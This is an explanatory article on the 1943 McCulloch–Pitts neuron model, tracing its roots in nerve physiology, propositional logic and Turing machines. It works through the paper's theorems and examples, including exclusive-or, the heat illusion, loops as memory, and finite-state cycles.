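# The McCulloch–Pitts neuron of 1943 and the origins of AI in logic, psychology and operations research

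## Nerves, logic and computing machines before 1943

The McCulloch–Pitts neuron is a simplified mathematical model of the nerve cell. Warren McCulloch, an American neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty, introduced it in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They treated a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not, and set out to prove that networks of such units can carry out logical operations on the signals they receive. Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people, became a field with its own name only in the mid-1950s. Many of its researchers later called the 1943 paper the field's first work.

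The paper is short and notoriously hard to read. It assumes knowledge of the nerve physiology of its day and a good deal of symbolic logic, and its mathematical part ends with a comparison to Alan Turing's abstract computer. A reader needs only the basics of all three.

### The nerve cell around 1940

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a body (the soma) and a fibre (the axon) that carries signals away from it. The signal is the nerve impulse, a brief wave of electrical change along the fibre. The Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian described the impulse in his Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932). Physiologists had to record voltages of a few millionths of a volt that lasted a few thousandths of a second. After each impulse the fibre goes through a refractory period in which it cannot respond again, so it works in a series of separate impulses.

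The finding that mattered most to McCulloch and Pitts was the all-or-none law, which states that a nerve cell sends either a full impulse or none. Around the turn of the century, the physiologist Francis Gotch noticed that the electrical wave in a nerve lasted equally long after a weak shock and a strong one. A weak disturbance would be unlikely to last as long as a strong one, so Gotch suggested that every fibre always gave the same response and that a strong shock merely brought in more fibres. Keith Lucas, Adrian's teacher, then gradually increased the stimulus to a band of muscle containing only a few fibres. The contraction grew in sudden steps, and there were never more steps than fibres.

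Direct evidence from nerve, rather than muscle, came only with the valve amplifier. In the mid-1920s Adrian and Yngve Zotterman cut down a small frog muscle until it contained a single sense organ, stretched it, and recorded the impulses that passed up the one remaining nerve fibre. In records of this kind the impulses were all the same size, however hard the pull, but their frequency rose from about ten a second to fifty or more as the stretch increased.

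The all-or-none law therefore applies to the single impulse, not the whole message. A fibre can signal the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, and a nerve by how many of its fibres fire, and both vary by degrees. A physiologist in 1940 could fully accept the law and still think of nerves as carrying graded quantities. Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who founded a school of mathematical biology in Chicago, similarly wrote differential equations that linked the intensity of excitation to the frequency of impulses, as Tara Abraham recounts in *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002). The physiology allowed researchers to treat nerves as logical devices but did not require them to.

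The axon of one neuron meets the body of the next at a synapse, a term that Charles Sherrington coined, according to *Insights into the life and work of Sir Charles Sherrington* (2010). Sherrington, who shared the 1932 Nobel Prize with Adrian, had worked out much of what physiologists knew about how cells act on one another. McCulloch and Pitts open their paper by stating that nobody had found a case in which excitation through one synapse alone made a neuron fire. According to their summary, several impulses had to arrive at neighbouring synapses within less than a quarter of a millisecond, and their combined effect had to exceed the neuron's threshold. In the 1943 model, the threshold is simply the number of simultaneous exciting inputs that a unit needs in order to fire.

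A neuron fires more than half a millisecond after impulses reach it. Impulses travel along axons at speeds ranging from under one metre per second in thin fibres to over 150 in thick ones, but thin fibres are usually short and thick ones long, so travel times differ little. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that only the delay at the synapse needed to be counted.

Some impulses stop a neuron from firing, an effect called inhibition that physiologists had found hard to believe in. Sherrington (1932) recalled in *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor* that after experimenters first found a nerve that quieted its muscle, the vagus nerve of the heart, physiologists took ten years to accept the result. Evidence of inhibition inside the nervous system itself followed in 1863, when Ivan Sechenov weakened a frog's leg reflexes by stimulating its midbrain.

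Sherrington's own contribution was to measure inhibition. He triggered a standard reflex twitch in a leg muscle, then repeated the test with a volley of inhibiting impulses just before the exciting ones and saw how much of the twitch was left. Two inhibiting volleys reduced the twitch more than one did, and an extra exciting volley in between cancelled part of the inhibition. Sherrington concluded that the two influences add algebraically at the individual neuron, like positive and negative numbers. On this view inhibition comes in degrees, and strong excitation can overcome weak inhibition. McCulloch and Pitts later replaced this with a cruder rule, arguing that experiments had not yet settled the matter for the fastest kinds of inhibition and that the difference would not affect their results.

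Sherrington also found that inhibitory impulses showed no sign of differing in kind from excitatory ones, and that an impulse's effect depended on where it arrived. McCulloch and Pitts generalized this, holding that nervous impulses differ only in when and where they occur. If so, a logician could describe everything that a nervous system signals with a list of which neurons fired and when, in which each entry is a yes or no.

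### Propositions and truth tables

Logicians already had a well-developed theory of propositions, or statements, which are sentences that can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" is a proposition, unlike a question or a command. Propositional logic, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, treats such statements as indivisible and studies how they combine. It mainly uses the words AND, OR and NOT. "A AND B" is true when both parts are true. "A OR B" is true when at least one part is true. "NOT A" is true when A is false.

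These words are truth-functional, which means that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. Many ordinary words are not truth-functional. "Two and two make four" and "somebody is reading an encyclopedia" are both true, but only the first stays true with "necessarily" in front of it. One can apply truth-functional logic without knowing what the statements are about.

A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the parts of a statement and gives the result for each. For a burglar alarm, A could stand for "the door is open" and B for "the owner has switched the alarm off". The bell should ring when A is true and B is false.

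| A | B | NOT B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B (the bell rings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | false | false |

Each column on the right is a Boolean function, a rule that turns a list of true-or-false inputs into one true-or-false output. It is named after George Boole, the English mathematician who put logic into algebraic form in the mid-nineteenth century. With two inputs the table has four rows, and since the output in each row can be true or false, there are 2⁴, or sixteen, possible functions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ rows and 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions, so three inputs give 256.

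AND, OR and NOT are enough to express every Boolean function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) gives a method for doing this from a truth table. For each row that should come out true, the inputs are joined with AND, with NOT in front of those that are false in that row. The results are then joined with OR. For "A or B but not both", two rows should come out true, and the method yields (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). If no rows should come out true, A AND NOT A works. A theory that has simple units for AND, OR and NOT can therefore combine them to compute any Boolean function.

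Propositional logic was not new in 1943. The Stoics had studied "and", "or" and "if" in the third century BCE. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead gave the logic a set of axioms in *Principia Mathematica*, which began to appear in 1910 and aimed to derive mathematics from logic. Emil Post and Ludwig Wittgenstein popularized truth tables in 1921. By 1940 the American engineer Claude Shannon had shown that the same logic describes electrical switches. Two switches in series pass a current only if both are closed (AND), and two in parallel pass it if either is closed (OR). Shannon's circuits made it clear that the logic applies to any two states, whatever their physical form.

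A neuron responds to its inputs only after a delay, but a truth table does not represent the order of events. McCulloch and Pitts had to add time to the logic before they could use it to describe neurons.

### Turing's machine

The other idea that the 1943 paper takes as given comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), by the English mathematician Alan Turing. The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", came from the school of the mathematician David Hilbert. It is the question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide if any given statement is provable in a logic that has "all" and "some" as well as AND, OR and NOT. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing first had to say exactly what a procedure is.

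Turing started from a person calculating on paper and reduced the activity to simple operations. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next: it may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. For example, a two-state machine can write 010101 without end. In its first state it prints 0, moves right and enters its second state, in which it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the tape is unlimited so that no problem counts as uncomputable merely because the machine ran out of memory. Turing contended that these operations cover everything a person does in computing a number, and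 proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert's problem. The American logician Alonzo Church coined the name "Turing machine" in a review the following year.

Without its tape, a Turing machine is a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states and no unlimited memory. McCulloch and Pitts compare their networks with Turing's machine both with and without a tape, and reach different results in the two cases.

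### From 1936 to 1958

Cybernetics and operations research were wider movements of the same years. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the late 1940s. Operations research, which began around the Second World War, uses mathematics and measurement to improve military and business decisions.

The main events, in order:

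- 1936: Turing's paper on computable numbers reaches the London Mathematical Society in May and appears at the end of the year.
- 1938: Rashevsky publishes *Mathematical Biophysics*, which models living cells, nerves included, in the way that physicists model matter.
- 1943: McCulloch and Pitts publish their paper in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, the journal of Rashevsky's group.
- 1945: The mathematician John von Neumann writes the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated June 30, and according to the website History of Information circulates it privately to twenty-four people. It is the first theoretical description of a stored-program computer, a machine that keeps its instructions in memory alongside its data.
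- 1946 to 1953: The Macy meetings, a series of ten conferences under McCulloch's chairmanship, bring together mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists, and become the main forum of cybernetics.
- 1956: The Dartmouth workshop, a summer meeting in New Hampshire, gives AI its usual date of birth.
- 1958: The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron, a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of its connections.

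### The question in dispute

McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper was about nerves and appeared in a journal of biophysics, which makes it an odd first work for a field that builds machines. Its closing pages discuss knowledge, psychology and psychiatry, and propose no intelligent machine. Yet Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, trace both the digital computer and the artificial neural network to it. Abraham notes that historians and scientists often treat the paper as fundamental to AI, but also presents it as a product of the early twentieth-century effort to apply mathematics to the nervous system. Where did AI come from, and how much of it came through McCulloch and Pitts?

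There are four main accounts of the origins of AI. In the first, AI grew out of theories of the brain, once McCulloch and Pitts had shown how nerve cells might reason. In a rival account, it began with mathematical logic and the computing machines that Turing and von Neumann described, and emerged when people programmed those machines to reason. In the third, it came from cybernetics and the psychology of learning, where researchers studied how animals and machines pursue goals and change with experience. In the fourth, it came from operations research and the study of decisions, where researchers studied how people and organisations choose well with limited time and information.

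## How the McCulloch–Pitts neuron works

In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts posed two mathematical problems about nets of neurons: to calculate what any given net will do, and to find a net that will do a specified thing, when such a net exists. Both problems required a neuron simple enough to describe in logic, so they idealized the nerve cell by making five assumptions.

### The five assumptions

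1. A neuron's activity follows the all-or-none law.
2. A neuron fires only when impulses excite a certain fixed number of its synapses at almost the same time. The number does not depend on the neuron's earlier activity or on where the synapses lie.
3. The delay at the synapse is the only delay that matters.
4. One active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that time, whatever its other inputs (absolute inhibition).
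5. The structure of the net does not change.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nerves violate the second and fifth assumptions. Their introduction describes how a neuron, after its refractory period, sometimes becomes easier to excite than normal and then harder before it settles, so a real threshold depends on earlier activity. They also accepted that learning alters a net permanently, so that a stimulus that once had no effect can later make a neuron fire. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, says they also admitted that the fourth assumption was false. That is a little strong, since they treated the question as open.

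McCulloch and Pitts argued that the model's false assumptions make no difference to the logic. For any net whose thresholds and connections change, they said, one can substitute a "fictitious" net with fixed thresholds and connections that behaves in the same way. Abraham stresses that they firmly limited this claim to a formal equivalence and denied that it explained what happens in real nerves. McCulloch later described the formal neurons as "deliberately as impoverished as possible".

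The third assumption did the most to make logic usable. As Piccinini explains, it lets time advance in equal steps for the whole net, with the events of one step affecting only the next. McCulloch and Pitts could therefore add time to propositional logic by describing each impulse with a statement that is true or false at a numbered step. Rashevsky's equations had described frequencies rather than individual impulses.

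### The rule for firing

In the paper's notation N₁(t) means that neuron 1 fires at step t. A unit fires at step t+1 if two conditions hold at step t: its active exciting inputs reach the threshold, and none of its inhibitory inputs is active. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, writes the rule in modern symbols, with x = 1 for a unit that fires and x = 0 for one that does not:

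xᵢ(t+1) = 1 if Σⱼ xⱼ(t) ≥ θᵢ and every xₖ(t) = 0; otherwise xᵢ(t+1) = 0.

Here j runs over the excitatory inputs of unit i, k runs over its inhibitory inputs, and θᵢ is its threshold. In the 1943 paper, excitation has to exceed the threshold, not just reach it. Since inputs are counted in whole numbers, exceeding a threshold of one is the same as reaching a threshold of two, so either convention can describe the same neurons.

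An axon can make several contacts with the same neuron, and each contact counts separately towards the threshold. In the paper's diagrams every neuron needs two excited contacts. This is enough to build four basic nets, which differ only in their wiring:

| Operation | Contacts from neuron 1 | Contacts from neuron 2 | The receiving neuron fires at t if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | two exciting | none | N₁(t−1) |
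| OR | two exciting | two exciting | N₁(t−1) or N₂(t−1) |
| AND | one exciting | one exciting | N₁(t−1) and N₂(t−1) |
| AND-NOT | two exciting | one inhibitory | N₁(t−1) and not N₂(t−1) |

The burglar alarm described earlier is an AND-NOT unit, in which the door sensor excites the bell and the owner's switch inhibits it.

Later writers often attribute to the 1943 paper a different unit, in which each input has a positive or negative weight and the unit fires if the weights of its active inputs add up to at least the threshold. Piccinini quotes the neuroscientists Koch and Segev, who in 2000 credited McCulloch and Pitts with threshold units that have "appropriate synaptic weights". This is partly right, because two contacts from the same axon have the same effect as a weight of two. But in the 1943 model any active inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing, whereas a negative weight would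 only reduce the total.

If a unit with a threshold of two has three exciting inputs and one inhibitory input, all active, a weighted unit and the 1943 unit can behave differently. With a weight of 1 on each exciting input and −1 on the inhibitory input, the sum is 2, so the weighted unit fires but the 1943 unit does not. If the inhibitory weight is −2, the sum is only 1 and neither unit fires. Dehghani points out that the weighted rule reproduces the original only when the negative weights are large enough to overcome any excitation that could occur. The 1943 paper also lacks a procedure for adjusting weights, and later machines that learn depend on such a procedure.

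### From a net to a formula, and back

The first three theorems concern nets without circles, in which no chain of connections leads from a neuron back to itself. The neurons that receive no connections from others are the net's inputs, and in an animal they would include the sensory receptors. McCulloch and Pitts wanted to express the activity of every other neuron in terms of what the inputs did earlier.

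Theorem I establishes that this is always possible, and its proof is a recipe. Take a neuron with a threshold of two, exciting inputs a, b and c, and an inhibitory input d. List every combination of exciting inputs that is large enough, join them with OR, and add that the inhibitory input must be silent. The neuron fires at step t if, at step t−1,

[(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)] and not d.

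If d is not an input neuron but one that fires whenever e or f fires, then "d at t−1" can be replaced by "e or f at t−2". Repeating this substitution eventually produces a formula that mentions only input neurons, because in a net without circles every path traced backwards ends at an input. If the neuron were part of a circle, it would eventually appear in its own formula.

The resulting formulas use only the four operations in the table: a shift of one step into the past, OR, AND and AND-NOT. McCulloch and Pitts called them temporal propositional expressions. Theorem II is the converse of Theorem I. For every such formula, there is a net without circles that behaves as the formula describes. To build it, one starts with the innermost brackets, makes the basic net for each operation, and uses its output as an input to the next.

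Each unit takes one step, so a branch with three units delivers its result two steps later than a branch with one. To compare the two results, the net needs two relay neurons in the shorter branch to delay its signal. The complete net then gives the right answer, but a fixed number of steps late. McCulloch and Pitts allowed for this delay in their definition of what a net can realize, arguing that physiology was not yet exact enough to justify anything stricter. Piccinini notes that their proof was not quite a complete mathematical induction, since they did not show how to combine nets of arbitrary size, but he treats this as a technicality.

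The theorem guarantees that a net exists, but the net may be very large, and an animal might never acquire it. For a unit that should fire when an odd number of its ten inputs are active, the truth-table method gives a formula with 512 AND terms. Indefinitely many nets also satisfy any one formula, as McCulloch and Pitts observed, so nobody can work out a net's wiring from its behaviour alone.

### Why a silent net stays silent

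Logical formulas can use NOT freely, but the four basic operations do not include a plain NOT. Under Theorem III, a net without circles can realize a combination of statements about what its inputs did at given earlier steps if, and only if, the combination is false when all of those statements are false, meaning that the last line of its truth table is "false".

OR, AND and AND-NOT all give "false" when both of their parts are false, so any formula built from them is false when all its statements are false. To prove the converse, write the formula as a list of AND terms joined by OR, as in the truth-table method. If the formula is false when all its statements are false, every term must contain at least one statement without a NOT, because a term made only of negated statements would be true in that case. Each term can therefore be written as "these inputs fired, and not any of those", which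 is an AND-NOT.

Every threshold is above zero, so a unit cannot fire unless an active input has excited it. This rules out any function that is true when every input is silent, such as "not A", "neither A nor B" and "if A then B". Eight of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs remain.

A net needs a source that is always active to produce the other eight. Dehghani builds NOT from a unit that this source excites at every step and that A inhibits. The unit fires whenever A has been silent, so it computes "source and not A". A circle can serve as the source. McCulloch and Pitts note that a circle started once by an input neuron can replace a neuron that stays active on its own.

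Inhibition is just as necessary. In a net with only excitatory connections, an extra active input can never stop a unit from firing, so the net cannot compute "A and not B". The computer scientist Manuel Blum argued in *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus*, written in 1977, that the mathematics required inhibition even though physiologists then had no evidence of it in the cortex, and that they found the evidence later. His point applies only to the cortex, since Sherrington had already measured inhibition in reflexes, and McCulloch and Pitts cited recent findings of inhibition that took less than a millisecond.

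Frederic Fitch, a logician at Yale, reviewed the paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1944 and pointed out that, despite the word "calculus" in its title, it did not offer a logical calculus in the usual sense. As Piccinini explains the objection, a calculus has a grammar, which determines which expressions are well formed, and a deductive system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. McCulloch and Pitts defined a grammar and a way of matching expressions with nets, but no deductive system. Readers can therefore use their method to write down what a net does, but not to derive new theorems about nets by stated rules.

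This undermines the paper's title more than its theorems. For nets without circles, the formulas belong to ordinary propositional logic with time labels, and a truth table can show whether two of them are equivalent. The notation was a greater obstacle. It combined the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's symbols with those of *Principia Mathematica*, and the historian of science Lily Kay reports general agreement, which McCulloch came to share, that this made the paper needlessly hard to follow.

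### Exclusive-or

"A or B but not both", which logicians call exclusive-or, is false when A and B are both false, so by Theorem III a net without circles can compute it. A single unit cannot compute it, even with the later kind of weights. Dehghani proves this using only the four rows of the truth table. In the proof, the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ.

- When only A is active the unit must fire, so w₁ ≥ θ.
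- When only B is active the unit must fire, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- When neither is active the unit must not fire, so 0 < θ.
- When both are active the unit must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions.

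A single unit of the original 1943 kind cannot compute exclusive or, which requires it to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Each input must be able to fire the unit alone, so neither can be inhibitory. But if either excitatory input is enough to fire the unit, it will also fire when both are active.

Three units in two stages solve the problem. In the first stage, A and B both feed an OR unit and an AND unit. In the second, the OR unit excites an output unit and the AND unit inhibits it. If the inputs arrive at step 0, the net runs as follows, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence:

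| A at step 0 | B at step 0 | OR unit at step 1 | AND unit at step 1 | Output at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When both inputs are active, the OR unit excites the output unit enough to make it fire, but an inhibitory signal from the AND unit arrives at the same step and stops it from firing. The net works only because both first-stage units have the same delay.

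### The heat illusion

McCulloch and Pitts give one example from psychology. A cold object that touches the skin only briefly produces a sensation of heat. If the object stays longer, by their account, a person feels only cold, with no warmth beforehand. Physiologists knew that the skin has separate receptors for heat and cold. McCulloch and Pitts had to design a net that connects these receptors to sensations so that it reproduces the illusion.

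Neuron 1 is the heat receptor and neuron 2 the cold receptor. Neuron 3 stands for a sensation of heat and neuron 4 for a sensation of cold. For simplicity, the paper supposes that cold must last two steps before a person feels it as cold. The requirements are:

N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

Under the first formula, a person feels heat if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. Under the second, the person feels cold if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. Both formulas are false when all their parts are false, so Theorem III applies, and the method of Theorem II produces the net by working outwards from the innermost parts of each formula.

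The innermost part is a relay neuron, a, which fires one step after the cold receptor, neuron 2, and so acts as a one-step memory of it. Neuron 4 is an AND unit that takes its inputs from a and neuron 2, and it fires if the cold has lasted two steps. An AND-NOT unit, b, takes the same two inputs, but neuron 2 inhibits it, so b fires if the cold was present and has just stopped. Neuron 3 is an OR unit that fires if either neuron 1 or b has fired.

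The table shows the steps at which each neuron fires when the cold receptor is active for one step and for two.

| Neuron | Cold for one step | Cold for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (cold receptor) | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| a (relay) | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| b (cold has stopped) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 (sensation of cold) | never | 2 |
| 3 (sensation of heat) | 3 | 4 |

After the one-step stimulus, the relay fires at step 1, but the receptor is already silent, so neuron 4 lacks its second input and does not fire. Nothing inhibits b, so it fires and sets off the illusory sensation of heat. After the two-step stimulus, the relay and the receptor are both active at step 1. Neuron 4 fires, the receptor inhibits b, and the sensation of cold occurs without a sensation of heat before it.

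The last entry in the table differs from what McCulloch and Pitts described. When the longer cold ends, the relay stays active one step longer than the receptor, so b fires at step 3 and neuron 3 signals heat at step 4. Neuron 3 also signals heat two steps after any other cold stimulus of two or more steps ends. Piccinini's gloss, that two successive impulses from the cold receptor excite neuron 4 instead of neuron 3, is correct only while the cold lasts. The net realizes the printed formula, but the formula does not match a sensation "only of cold".

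The error can be fixed by having neuron 4 also inhibit b. Then b cannot fire at the end of a cold stimulus long enough for a person to feel as cold, and the one-step case is unaffected. The error does not affect the theorems, but it shows how easily a formula with time labels can go wrong, even in a net of six neurons.

McCulloch and Pitts used the example to make the philosophical point that how well perception corresponds to the outside world depends on the nerve connections between the two. It was not a serious account of the skin. Each step represents a synaptic delay of about half a millisecond, so a touch lasting a tenth of a second would take a hundred steps or more. McCulloch and Pitts also said that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to other nets with the same illusion.

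### Replacing complicated neurons with simple ones

Theorems IV to VII show that the false assumptions do no harm. Each takes a property of real neurons that the model leaves out and shows that simple units, suitably connected, can imitate it. McCulloch and Pitts call two assumptions about neurons equivalent if anything a net can do under one can also be done by some net under the other, though the wiring and delay may differ.

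Theorem IV deals with two kinds of inhibition, absolute and relative in the paper's terms. An absolute inhibitory impulse vetoes a neuron's firing, while a relative one raises its threshold by one. Suppose either of two exciting inputs can normally fire a neuron. When a relative inhibitor is also active, both are needed. Three units with absolute inhibition can produce the same result one step later. The first fires if either exciting input is active and the inhibitor is silent. The second fires only if all three inputs are active. The third fires if either of the first two has fired.

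The reverse replacement is easier. If each inhibitory axon makes enough contacts, it raises the threshold above what the excitatory inputs can reach, so relative inhibition acts as a veto.

Relative inhibition closely matches Sherrington's finding that excitation and inhibition add like positive and negative numbers. It also makes the neuron essentially the same as the later weighted unit. If each inhibitory impulse raises the threshold by one, the neuron fires when excitation minus inhibition, a weighted sum with whole-number weights, reaches the original threshold. Whether inhibition vetoes firing or is subtracted from excitation matters a good deal for what one unit can compute, but hardly at all for what a net can.

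Theorem V concerns extinction, the paper's term for a neuron's reduced readiness to fire after it has been active. Suppose that firing raises a neuron's threshold by a certain amount at each of the next few steps, after which it returns to normal. A neuron with a constant threshold can imitate this if loops of increasing length run from it back to itself, each ending in the appropriate number of inhibitory contacts. When the neuron fires, impulses travel along all the loops and return at successive steps, and each impulse makes the neuron harder to fire for that step. The construction uses relative inhibition, which Theorem IV then converts to absolute.

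Theorem VI does the same for facilitation, in which earlier activity makes a neuron easier to excite, and temporal summation, in which successive impulses combine. A chain of relay neurons can delay an earlier impulse so that it reaches the target at the same time as a later one. In the paper's example, neuron 2 fires if neuron 1 has fired at each of the last two steps. Neuron 2 needs only one direct contact from neuron 1, one contact through a relay, and a threshold of two. The same circuit detects lasting cold in the heat illusion. McCulloch and Pitts used it to warn physiologists that a large group of neurons can add up impulses over time even if no single neuron in it does.

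In all three cases, the complexity shifts from the cell to the wiring. Blum recalls that McCulloch likewise believed the brain's intelligence lies in the complexity of its circuits, not of its neurons.

### Learning with fixed connections

Theorem VII states that circles of neurons can replace synapses that change through learning. McCulloch and Pitts considered the simplest change that could make learning possible. Some endings of an axon cannot at first excite the next neuron, but they permanently become ordinary exciting synapses if that neuron ever fires while they are active.

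In the modern notation that Kay uses, the paper's example is

N₃(t) = N₂(t−1) or [N₁(t−1) and, at some time x before t−1, N₁(x) and N₂(x)].

Neuron 2 can always fire neuron 3, but neuron 1 can do so only if it has fired together with neuron 2 before. If neuron 2 signals food, neuron 1 signals a bell, and neuron 3 makes a dog salivate, the formula describes a dog that salivates at the bell after hearing it once with food.

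Adding one neuron, m, lets the bell fire neuron 3 without food once the two signals have arrived together, and no synapse has to change. Like the other neurons, m needs two excited contacts to fire. The bell neuron and the food neuron each make one contact with m, and m makes two contacts with itself. Neither signal alone can start m, but when both arrive together m fires, and from then on it excites itself at every step. Food has two contacts on neuron 3, while the bell and m have one each. Food alone therefore fires neuron 3. The bell alone does not, but the bell and m together do.

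If the bell rings alone at step 0, nothing happens. At step 1 it rings with food, so neuron 3 and m both fire at step 2, and m keeps firing. When the bell rings alone again at step 5, neuron 3 does fire, at step 6. From outside, the connection between bell and saliva seems to have grown stronger, although no connection in the network has changed.

The paper has no learning rule, and this construction does not supply one. The designer must decide in advance which signals the net can come to associate, and must provide a circle for each. The theory does not specify which connections should change, or by how much, for a net to do better at a task. According to Dehghani, the 1943 net holds its memory in the current activity of its units, whereas later learning machines store it in connections that change more slowly.

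McCulloch and Pitts did not believe that animals learn by keeping impulses going round loops. They noted that learning can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, and they took it to be a lasting change in the nerves. A circulating impulse is unlikely to explain this, because the memory disappears if the activity stops even once. They needed the theorem only to show that a net that learns could still be described in their logic.

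With this change, McCulloch and Pitts gave up the simplicity of the first three theorems. Learning and extinction now depend on circles, and for a net with circles the substitutions of Theorem I never end. The neuron m could have started firing one step ago or a million steps ago, so no formula that refers to a fixed number of past steps can describe its firing.

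## What nets with loops can compute

A loop gives a net memory, as the self-exciting neuron m did in the example of the bell and the food. The simplest case needs only one input, N, and one neuron, M. As in the earlier nets, M fires if at least two of its exciting contacts are active. N makes two contacts with M, and M makes two with itself, so that

M(t) = N(t−1) or M(t−1).

If M starts silent, its firing shows that N has fired at some point, but not when or how often.

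With one contact in place of each pair, M needs both sources at once:

M(t) = N(t−1) and M(t−1).

This version has to be firing at the start, and it keeps firing only while N fires at every step. If N misses a single step, this version stops permanently.

In their tenth and last theorem, McCulloch and Pitts used these two units to express "at some earlier step" and "at every earlier step", which propositional logic cannot do for a past of unlimited length. They also used a ring of n neurons, each able to fire the next, in which an impulse returns to its starting point every n steps. Such rings let a net respond at every third or every tenth step, for example. They thought that combining these devices with loop-free nets probably covered most practical purposes.

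Both memory units work only if they start in the right state. The American logician Stephen Kleene examined this problem in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. If a net had an infinite past, M might be firing because it always had been, even if N had never fired. Kleene proved that such a net could reliably indicate only what had happened in a fixed number of recent steps. He therefore assumed that every net begins at step 1, in a state that its designer chooses.

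He illustrated the danger with a story about robots for an imaginary navy. Each robot was supposed to abandon ship if it had smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. Three steps after the robots were switched on in the harbour, they all went overboard. Their neurons were silent at the start, just as they would have been after three hours without the smell of a rat.

A net without loops can also store a memory by passing an impulse down a chain of relay neurons, but Kleene showed that this would work badly over a lifetime. Suppose that Solomon Grundy, of the nursery rhyme, burns his hand on the stove on Monday. One part of the net would have to keep him away from the stove on Tuesday, and a partly different one on Wednesday. For an event at the age of ten to affect behaviour at sixty, the chain would need more than a trillion neurons, more than a brain contains. Once Grundy had lived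 longer than an impulse takes to travel his longest chain, he would forget one day of his early life for each extra day he lived.

### Why a finite net must repeat itself

The state of a net at a given step is the list of which units are firing. Each unit is either on or off, so a net of N units has at most 2^N states. If the net's input does not change, its present state determines the next one. After at most 2^N steps, some state must occur for the second time, and the net then repeats what it did after the first. Every such net therefore ends in a repeating cycle, though it may pass through other states first. The cycle can be a single state that never changes.

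Dehghani gives an example with three units, x, y and z, and no outside input. At each step the state (x, y, z) becomes

(y, z, x and not y).

In the terms of the 1943 paper, x is a relay that copies y, y is a relay that copies z, and z is an AND-NOT unit that x excites and y inhibits. If x and z are firing at the start, the net runs as follows:

| Step | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
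| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The state at step 6 is the same as at step 3, so the net repeats the states of steps 3 to 5 forever and never returns to the first three. In these repeating states, a single impulse travels round the loop from x to z to y and back to x.

Two states are missing from the table. State 000 leads only to itself, since a silent net stays silent. State 111 leads to 110, as does 011, so an observer who finds the net in 110 cannot tell which of the two came before. McCulloch and Pitts noted that in their nets generally, the present state determines the next one but not always the previous one.

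The limit of 2^N states matters more in principle than in practice. A net of forty units has about 1.1 trillion states. At half a millisecond per step, a net that passed through all of them would take about seventeen years to repeat a state.

### The passage on Turing machines

McCulloch and Pitts compare their nets with Turing machines in one short passage at the end of the mathematical part. They claim that nets with a tape, scanners to read it and output neurons to operate it can compute all the numbers that a Turing machine can, and no others. Without a tape and scanners, nets with circles can compute some of these numbers, but not all of them and no others. McCulloch and Pitts write that this is "easily shown", but they offer no proof. As Piccinini points out, they also do not define what it means for a net to compute a number.

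The claims are nevertheless correct on a natural reading. Turing's machines compute a number by writing out its digits. A neuron in a net with no changing input can do the same in binary, firing for 1 and staying silent for 0. Because the net ends in a cycle, the digits eventually repeat, so the number is always a fraction. For instance, a ring of two neurons can produce 010101…, which is one third in binary. A Turing machine can also write out the square root of two, whose digits never settle into a repeating pattern.

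With a tape, the net can serve as the finite controller of a Turing machine. Loops store the controller's current state. The next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move are all Boolean functions of the current state and the scanned symbol, so a net can compute them, provided that each tape operation is delayed by the few steps this takes. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a net with a tape, because the net is a finite controller.

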